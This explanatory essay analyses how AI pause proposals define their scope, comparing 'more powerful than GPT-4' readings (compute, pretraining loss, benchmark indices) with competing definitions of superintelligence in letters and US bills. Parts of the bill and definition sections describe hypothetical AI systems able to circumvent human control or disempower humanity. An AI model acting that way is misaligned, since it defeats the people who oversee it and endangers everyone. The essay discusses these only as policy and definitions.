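# Defining what an AI pause covers: "more powerful than GPT-4" versus "superintelligence"

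## The two calls for a pause and what a pause rule has to specify

An AI pause halts some of the work of building more capable artificial intelligence, either because developers agree to stop or because governments require it. Pauses can range from a break of a few months in training the largest models to a standing ban on machines that outthink people. They differ mainly in the wording that defines which systems nobody may build.

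The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, issued both calls. In March 2023 it published an open letter against training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and in October 2025 a Statement calling for a prohibition on "superintelligence". "More powerful than GPT-4" is a reference-model threshold, a limit set by comparison with a named existing model. "Superintelligence" is a capability-level target, a limit set at a described level of ability, which according to the institute no system had yet reached. The choice between them largely determines the coverage of a pause, meaning the systems, activities and actors to which it applies.

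### The letter of March 2023

The central request of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is that all AI laboratories immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the language model OpenAI had released about a week earlier, and wait at least six months before resuming. The signatories want the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and if laboratories cannot enact it quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium." They want laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, that make any compliant system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The request "does not mean a pause on AI development in general", and the signatories want research to continue on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust.

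The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other AI experts, and with the heads of several nonprofits. Most signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March 2023, and a week later Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Early totals are unreliable because the text leaked before its embargo ended and some people maliciously added the names of others who had not signed. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, reported over 30,000 signatures on 31 March, but the institute's own copy of 5 May shows 27,565. By August 2026 the institute's website showed 31,810.

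No pause followed. Within days, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had declined to commit to one (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*). According to *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), none of the major companies heeded the call, and Musk was quietly founding a competitor at the time. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the institute's president, said in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that he had never expected an immediate halt and had mainly wanted to make it safe to discuss one. The letter did better by that standard. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) pointed to a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and a coming summit in Britain. The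 psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, was less impressed and noted there that no new laws had passed.

### The Statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that stays in place at least until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably". The sentence does not define superintelligence. According to the context paragraph above it, leading AI companies aim to build, in the coming decade, superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The reposted version of the institute's launch release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), sets a slightly lower bar, with "most"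 instead of "essentially all".

The institute launched the Statement on 22 October 2025 with more than 700 signatories, according to RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025). They included Bengio, Russell and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The total grew quickly. The blogger thezvi recorded 32,214 names in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* gave over 50,000. The Statement's own site listed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's main site listed 134,015 in August. At the launch, the institute also released a US poll in which 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence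 until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

Within a year, legislators had taken up the idea. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported bills in both the United States and Britain. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on the most advanced AI systems. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill is unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled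 Congress.

Two days earlier, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing before deployment and raised the possibility of an international institution, but did not ask for a pause. President Trump rejected any international scheme that same week. By then, the institute's own demands had expanded to cover kinds of work as well as kinds of system. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) called for licensing and for a halt to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. According to a hostile account in the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), the same worry had led the AI developer Anthropic to revive the idea of a pause in June.

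### How developers make and run a model

A pause has to apply at some stage of a model's development or use, and what an outsider could measure varies considerably between stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, a language model processes a very large amount of text and, at each point, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

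In post-training, developers turn that predictor into an assistant or an agent. They train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Post-training can add a lot of skill, particularly at long chains of reasoning, after pretraining has ended.

Inference is running the finished model. Each answer uses computing power, called inference compute, and a developer can often get better answers from an unchanged model by letting it reason for longer.

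Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), not operations per second. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second does 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in 1,000 seconds.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text, usually text that developers kept out of its training. For a passage of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

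$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

the average of minus the logarithm of the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that really came next. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss would be log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. Its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, would be 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time, and a lower figure means better prediction.

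A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as programming problems or exam questions, with a scoring rule. Benchmarks measure what a model can do regardless of how much compute went into training it, though the score also depends on the tools and inference compute the tester allows.

### The six parts of a pause rule

A pause rule needs six parts so that inspectors can apply it and companies can know they are obeying it, though a public appeal can leave most details open.

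Drafters have to specify which systems a pause covers, and most of the effort in both texts goes into this. One rule can cover several categories. The Sanders–Casar bill has one for the most advanced systems and another for superintelligence, which Cappelletti describes as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable enough to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The second part of that description depends on what a system could do to people, so it might cover a machine that is worse than humans at many ordinary tasks.

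A pause could cover training, development as a whole, deployment (putting a model into use) or research. The 2023 letter covers only training, and the Future of Life Institute confirmed in its FAQs that systems already on the market could stay there. The Statement uses "development", which is broader and vaguer. It clearly includes training and may include the experiments that lead up to a training run. Under rules that apply only at deployment, the dangerous thing already exists by the time there is a system to test. Albergotti raised this objection with Tegmark, who had proposed an AI regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Tegmark answered that governments regulate hazardous biology at the research stage, inside biosafety laboratories. That answer seems right if the worry is a system that escapes control before anyone releases it, and it means the rule has to cover training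 and perhaps research. In their September 2026 call, the leaders ask for tests before deployment, which come too late for that danger.

A pause could cover every developer in the world or only a short list of companies. The 2023 letter addresses "all AI labs", but the institute's FAQs refer to "a very small pool of actors" with the means to train beyond GPT-4. That was a reasonable description in 2023, when training was expensive, but the pool widens as training gets cheaper, so a rule that lists companies would need revision. Drafters must also decide whether to include government laboratories and armed forces, which neither text mentions.

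The criterion is the measurable test that determines whether a system or activity falls under the rule. "More powerful" is not yet a criterion, because power has no agreed unit. Within days of publication, the institute's FAQs included the complaint that "we don't even know" what the phrase means. The institute replied that most researchers considered total computation a good proxy for a model's power, and that a pause could "for example" apply to training runs above some threshold, but it did not give a number. Pretraining loss and benchmark scores are the other obvious candidates, and each would cover a different set of models.

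The criterion has to be applied by a body with access to the evidence and the authority to stop a project. Fortune observed at the time that the 2023 letter calls for a verifiable pause without explaining how to verify it. The signatories did ask for new regulators and for tracking of "large pools of computational capability", but these were to be built alongside the pause and could not have policed it from the first day. In the interview with Albergotti, Tegmark said he would prefer each government to gain control over its own companies and then negotiate with the others. He thought large data centres were the easiest place to start, since few firms make the chips and the buildings are visible from space. The Sanders–Casar bill gives a new federal department the job of applying the criterion.

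Finally, a pause rule has to specify a lifting condition, which is what must be true before the pause ends. It can be a date, an event or a finding. The letter's "at least 6 months" is a minimum, and the letter names no event that would end the pause after that, although it says elsewhere that developers should build powerful systems only when confident that the risks are manageable. The Statement sets no duration, only its two conditions. The Sanders–Casar bill would end its temporary pause once federal rules are in place, which is easier to establish than a consensus among scientists but is weaker evidence that the technology is safe.

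| Part of the rule | 2023 letter | 2025 Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Covered system | Systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | "Superintelligence", with a description only in the context paragraph |
| Covered activity | Training | Development |
| Covered actors | "All AI labs" | Blank |
| Criterion | Blank; the later FAQs suggest a compute threshold, without a figure | Blank |
| Body that applies it | Mostly blank: laboratories themselves, then governments if they fail to act | Blank |
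| Lifting condition | A minimum of six months; no event that ends the pause | Scientific consensus and public buy-in; no judge of either |

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thought the Statement's lack of detail was a serious fault. In the exchange thezvi recounts, Ball argued that any worked-out version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because it would need a global body with essentially unchecked power. He also could not see how existing research would continue under a ban that lasts until someone has shown the technology to be safe. Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to regulate.

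Tegmark's comparison shows that a demand can reasonably come before its definitions. But the laws against child labour had to state ages and hours before an inspector could enforce them, and Ball is right that the equivalent figures for superintelligence are much harder to supply. The 2023 letter's more specific demand had its own drawback. thezvi declined to sign the letter but welcomed it at first, and later came to think that welcoming it had been a mistake, because opponents spent the following years treating anyone worried about advanced AI as a supporter of that pause.

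## What counts as more powerful than GPT-4

The 2023 letter compares future systems with GPT-4 but does not specify a measure of power. The measure could be training compute, in which case a laboratory breaks the pause when it starts a training run that uses more compute than GPT-4's did, regardless of how good the resulting model is. If the measure is pretraining loss, the pause covers any model that predicts text better than GPT-4 did before any post-training. Benchmark scores are closer to the ordinary meaning of "more powerful", by which the more powerful model is the one that solves more problems. "More powerful" could also mean more dangerous, in which case the pause covers any system that would help a weapon-maker more than GPT-4 would, or that would be harder to control.

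A system can count as more powerful than GPT-4 under one definition and not under another. In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute mentions a drug-discovery model that researchers showed in 2022 could design new biochemical weapons instead. The model cannot write an essay or fix a bug, so it would do worse than GPT-4 on almost any general benchmark, but it could well count as more powerful if power is judged by danger.

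### What the institute meant

The letter's wording suggests that "more powerful" refers mainly to size and compute. Its title refers to "giant" experiments, and the signatories want laboratories to step back from a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". They also endorse an earlier OpenAI statement that the most advanced projects might at some point have to "limit the rate of growth of compute", and say that point is now.

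Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's FAQs described the request as a pause on "models larger than GPT-4". Its newsletter of the same day used "large models" in the list of contents and "powerful models" in the item itself. Strictly, a model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and size is a poor guide to ability. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as the company's older model, Gopher, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, scores Chinchilla at 111 and Gopher at 104 on its index of capabilities. OpenAI has also never disclosed GPT-4's size.

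The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause*, a paper for governments dated 12 April 2023, could have settled the matter. But it describes the experiments to pause as those that "further scale up the size and general capabilities" of the most powerful systems, without ranking size against capabilities. According to the paper, a general-purpose model's training compute is mostly a good guide to its capabilities and the danger it poses. If that were always true, the choice of reading would hardly matter, because a model trained with more compute would also be more capable and more dangerous.

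The paper gives no threshold. Its chart of GPT-4's training compute uses an estimate by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, because OpenAI had not released a figure. Cottier estimated that GPT-4 used about eight times the compute of the next closest model, Google's Minerva, and about 70 times that of GPT-3. OpenAI had published a figure of roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for GPT-3, so the GPT-4 estimate is about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. For the legal definition, the institute endorsed economist Anton Korinek's plan for a national agency that would set its own threshold, based for example on compute or on how many people a system affects.

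"More powerful" most likely refers to compute, given these texts and the answer in the FAQs that total computation is a good proxy for power. But the institute never committed to this definition, and a company that preferred another could have found support for it in the same documents.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines test scores

Defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by test scores is difficult because models rarely take the same tests. Each benchmark is useful only for a short time, since weak models score near zero and strong ones soon score near 100%, and scores at either extreme don't show which model is better. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* by putting about 200 models and 40 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

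The method resembles item response theory, the statistics that exam boards use to compare students who answered different questions. Each model $m$ has one number for its capability, $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty, $D_b$, on the same scale, and a slope, $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$p_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model's expected score on a test depends on its capability minus the test's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%, and the slope of the curve determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. On a multiple-choice test, the curve starts at the guessing rate instead of zero, which is 25% with four options.

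Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 135 and a slope of 0.1. GPT-4 has an ECI of 125.8, which is 9.2 points below the difficulty, so its expected score is $1/(1+e^{0.92})$, or 28%. GPT-4.5, at 137.2, should score 55%, and GPT-5.2, at 152.0, should score 85%. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 100 and the same slope, GPT-4 would score 93% and GPT-5.2 would score 99%, so the test would barely separate them.

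A program estimates the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties by searching for the set of values that best reproduces all the recorded scores. If GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had no test in common, the program could still compare them through other models that share tests with each. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

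Ho and colleagues acknowledge that giving each model a single number is an oversimplification, that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that scores depend on how the tester runs the model. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. This matters little here, because "more powerful than GPT-4" only requires ranking models, not measuring the gaps between them. The post also says that benchmarks are partly a product of the models they measure, which is a more serious problem because a different choice of tests could change the ranking.

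There is some evidence that the choice of measure matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools, but did find it in other measures. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight limits.

### OpenAI's loss curve

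Until November 2026, outsiders could not try to apply the definition based on loss, because the leading laboratories kept their figures private. Then Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) to support a proposal for common limits between developers. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR. OpenAI measured all of them on the same held-out sample of its own code.

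The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. A Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), adds 0.902 for o3 and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. GPT-4o's loss corresponds to a perplexity of 2.47, equivalent to choosing among 2.47 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4.5's to 2.40. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

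GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is on the slow part of the curve. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees little difference between it and GPT-4, which is almost three years older (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

GPT-5.2 is far more capable than GPT-4 in practice. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), expert judges rated its work as good as or better than industry professionals' work in 70.9% of comparisons on well-specified tasks from 44 occupations. It also solved 40.3% of the problems in the main tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics questions. Its ECI is 26 points above GPT-4's, a larger gap than the one between GPT-4 and Google's 2022 model PaLM. A pause that defined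 power by pretraining loss might have allowed all of these gains.

One reason to doubt GPT-4's exact place on the curve is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on the size of the tokens. Suppose an old tokenizer cuts a passage into 100 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 90. If a new tokenizer cuts the passage into 90 longer tokens, a model that predicts the whole passage equally well has an average loss of 1.00, which looks worse. An uncorrected change of this kind would hide some of the improvement since GPT-4 and affect the comparison with every later OpenAI model. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) makes the same general point about vocabulary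 size. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes would remove most of the problem.

The sample of held-out text is also small, as OpenAI admits, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is but does not rule it out. The flat stretch could also be real and have a fairly ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that the research accumulated over those years then produced gains all at once in a model from around March 2026.

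Loss breaks from its trend in 2026, but the ECI does not. METR's researchers tentatively suggest that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Even with these doubts, loss is a poor measure of overall power. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to oaoage. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet score 130, 133 and 140 on the same index, again with nearly equal losses, which come from a different company's measurements. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among open-weight models, ECI rises about half as fast at constant perplexity as it does at the frontier. So even if a better test changed GPT-4's position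 on the curve, loss would still not capture the gains that developers make after pretraining.

### GPT-4's successors on three readings

The table below compares five later models with the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The ECI scores are from Epoch AI's December 2025 data, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | More training compute? | Lower pretraining loss? | Higher ECI? |
|---|---|---|---|
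| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Baseline, estimated at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Baseline | Baseline, 125.8 (114.6–132.7) |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Unknown | Too close to call | Slightly, but within the margin of error, 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Almost certainly not, about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | No comparable figure | Yes, 139.3 (135.2–141.2) |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Very probably | Yes | Very probably, 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |
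| o3 (April 2025) | Unknown | Too close to call | Yes, 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Unknown | Too close to call | Yes, 152.0 (149.0–157.0) |

GPT-4.5 is the only successor that probably counts as more powerful than GPT-4 under all three readings. A pause based on loss could have stopped it and permitted o3, even though o3's ECI is nearly ten points higher.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is the reverse case. Its developer disclosed that the base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4. Reinforcement learning added more, though probably not enough to close the gap. R1 nevertheless scores well above GPT-4, so it would have been stopped by a rule based on scores but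 not by one based on compute.

The readings also differ in who could settle a dispute. Outside testers can run benchmarks on any model they have access to, but only the developer knows the training compute of a closed model, and OpenAI has not published it for the successors in the table. Loss is even harder to compare with GPT-4's, because OpenAI's test text is private and other companies measure loss on their own code. The Rupture Brief reports that the resulting scales are not comparable, so Google or Anthropic could not tell from its own loss measurements whether a new model had passed GPT-4. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also regrets that OpenAI did not plot its losses against training FLOP, which would have shown how the two relate.

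The table has no column for danger because no scale like the ECI ranks these models by how dangerous they are. A regulator would need separate tests for biology, cyberattacks and the ability to evade control, and a model could score higher than GPT-4 on the biology test but the same on the other two.

### Cases the phrase does not settle

OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so a voluntary pause at that level would have required Google and Anthropic to stay below a number that only their competitor knew. A government could have ordered OpenAI to disclose the figure to a regulator, which could then have announced a limit. But that rule would be a limit in FLOP, and GPT-4 would only be the source of the number.

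A pause on training also has to apply before the new system exists. Compute suits this well because a developer knows roughly how much it will use by the time it books the chips. Loss is a reasonable second choice. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to Pachocki by Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. They can also measure it during training. Benchmark results come late. A developer could test unfinished versions and stop when one matches GPT-4, but post-training might then take the model well past that level. If the developer finds out only at the end that the model is too powerful, the training the pause was meant to prevent has already happened.

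GPT-4's score depends on the version. Epoch AI lists the original at 125.8, the June 2023 version at 121.9 and the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo at 127.3. The intervals are too wide to show that the June version was worse than the original, but an inspector would need to know which version to use as the threshold. Microsoft's phi-3-small, with only 7.4 billion parameters, scores 122.3, which is above the June version but below the original.

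Tools complicate the baseline further. By April 2023, as the Future of Life Institute noted in its policy paper, plug-ins already let ChatGPT order food and book travel through other services, which broadened the harm it could do. This didn't require training a new model. GPT-4 with a web browser and a program for running code can do things that the bare model cannot, and the letter doesn't specify which is the standard. A model's name also doesn't specify how long it may reason. GPT-5.2 comes in Instant, Thinking and Pro versions, and OpenAI obtained its published scores mostly at the highest reasoning effort. A usable definition would have to specify a dated version of GPT-4, its tools and its inference compute, and the same conditions for the model compared with it.

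Smaller models that outscore GPT-4 are the hardest case for anyone who reads "more powerful" as "larger". In Epoch AI's data, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3 27B both score just under 131, which is above GPT-4's score but within its interval. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 139.6 and is clearly ahead, since its entire interval is above GPT-4's. Such cases become more common as better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year.

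The letter also conflicts with itself if "more powerful" means scoring higher on benchmarks. The signatories want research to continue on making existing systems more accurate, and benchmarks mostly measure accuracy. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT answers with errors were 30% less common with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5.1. If a laboratory had spent the pause improving GPT-4 in that way, it would have followed the letter's recommendation while training a system that scored higher than GPT-4. The compute reading avoids most of this conflict, since a modest amount of extra training would hardly change the total.

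### The line in 2023 and the line now

The phrase served its original purpose better than these cases suggest. GPT-4 was a known product that legislators and journalists could try for themselves, so they could understand a request to build nothing stronger without a theory of intelligence. The phrase also set the limit exactly at the frontier, so it placed no burden on companies that could not afford to build a stronger model.

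The readings also mostly agreed at the time. Cottier's estimate put GPT-4 far ahead of every earlier model in compute, and GPT-4 also led Epoch AI's index, seven points ahead of GPT-3.5. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the first model from another developer to score higher in Epoch AI's data. It did so on 29 February 2024, almost a year after the letter and well after a six-month pause would have ended. A rough phrase would probably have been enough for those six months, because a training run much larger than GPT-4's needed thousands of specialised chips for months, and nobody would have had to argue about a few points on an index.

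If the phrase were applied today, what it forbids would vary widely with how it is read. Measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it would stop almost all training of useful general-purpose models. Epoch AI's December 2025 data had 75 entries above the original GPT-4, from ten developers in the United States, Britain, China and France. Twenty of them score within GPT-4's confidence interval, so their developers could dispute whether the rule applied. At least 19 of the 75 have weights that anyone can download. Under a literal reading, a hospital that trained one of those models a little further on its own records would be training a system more powerful than GPT-4.

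A compute threshold of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would be much narrower, covering the largest training runs but allowing models like DeepSeek-R1. A threshold set at GPT-4's pretraining loss would stop OpenAI from repeating its recent pretraining gains, which Mowshowitz says began with GPT-5.3, but might allow another model like GPT-5.2. If "more powerful" means more dangerous, developers could build a small general chatbot but not a specialised system for designing toxins.

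The letter covers only training, so under any of these readings companies could keep selling every model already on the market. Under the ECI reading, for example, OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model in November 2026, but a university could not train a new model as good as Phi-4.

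## What counts as superintelligence

The description of superintelligence in the Statement's context paragraph is one of several in use. All describe a machine that thinks at least as well as humans do, and usually much better, but they differ on how much better, at which tasks and compared with whom. Those differences hardly mattered while no machine came close to meeting any definition. By late 2026, whether superintelligence was still years away or arguably already commercially available depended on the definition used.

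### The definitions side by side

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design a better one, which would design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". This argument relies only on the ability to design machines, so a machine that excelled at that and was hopeless at everything else could start the explosion without meeting Good's definition.

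The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "superintelligence". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom notes that a chess program does not qualify because it is clever only at chess.

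The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to build superintelligence, defines it as "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". This is close to the Statement's context paragraph, but "smarter" refers to a quality of the machine, while the Statement's "outperform" refers to results, which a tester can observe. The Statement's "essentially all" also allows a few exceptions.

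The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025), sets a lower threshold. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all three of the following traits, or can easily be modified to have them. The AI can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments while pursuing broad objectives. It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks". It also has at least the potential to modify its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

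Little in that bill depends on the definition of superintelligence. Developers of systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must submit to federal testing or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Superintelligence comes up only in the testing programme's advice to Congress on how close it is and what to do about it, with nationalisation among the options.

The wording matters much more in the Sanders–Casar bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, because the bill bans what it defines. According to the sponsors' summary, it keeps "match or exceed" but drops the traits of autonomy and self-modification and replaces "most" with "a broad range". It also covers a system that could disempower humanity. Cappelletti instead reports "exceeds", which would leave out a system that only equals humans.

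| Source | How much better | Than whom | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "far surpass" | "any man however clever" | "all the intellectual activities" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | "much smarter" | "the best human brains" | "practically every field" |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "greatly exceeds" | "humans" | "virtually all domains of interest" |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | "substantially smarter" | "humans" | "all cognitive tasks" |
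| 2025 Statement, context paragraph | "significantly outperform" | "all humans" | "essentially all cognitive tasks" |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | "match or exceed" | Human performance, unspecified | "most domains or tasks" |
| Sanders–Casar summary | "match or exceed" | Human performance, unspecified | "a broad range of domains or tasks" |

Some people also define superintelligence as dangerous. In the institute's launch release, the actor Stephen Fry said superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that humans could neither understand nor control (Hardin). Under that definition, nobody could ever meet the Statement's condition that superintelligence "be done safely and controllably", so the prohibition would be permanent. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition has a similar problem. A system that outthought everyone but had no prospect of escaping oversight would not count as superintelligence,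 because it would lack the third trait.

### How it differs from artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system about as capable as a person at every kind of thinking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes superintelligence as theoretical AI that surpasses even an AGI that matches human reasoning.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, places AGI and superintelligence on one scale. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The next two levels require performance at the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. At the top level, superintelligence, the system outperforms every human.

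Some definitions keep AGI and superintelligence less far apart. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Outperforming humans is harder than matching them, so a system could count as superintelligence under the Sanders–Casar summary before it met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Similarly, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's opening text describes AI as advancing toward "human-level capabilities in virtually all domains", but a system could show the bill's second trait of superintelligence by reaching human level in only most domains.

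The definition of superintelligence became a practical issue on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders announced his planned ban the same day OpenAI released its Astra model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman is right, Astra at least matches humans across a broad range of tasks, and the ban would have covered a product already on the market.

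The Statement sets a higher threshold than AGI. Bengio said in the launch release that AI could surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks" within a few years, and treated superintelligence as further off. A company could therefore build AGI in the ordinary sense without breaking the prohibition, as long as the work did not also count as developing superintelligence.

### The uneven record of late 2026

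Four results from the autumn of 2026 make it possible to test these definitions on real systems.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic's AI, Claude, found the proof, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

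In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

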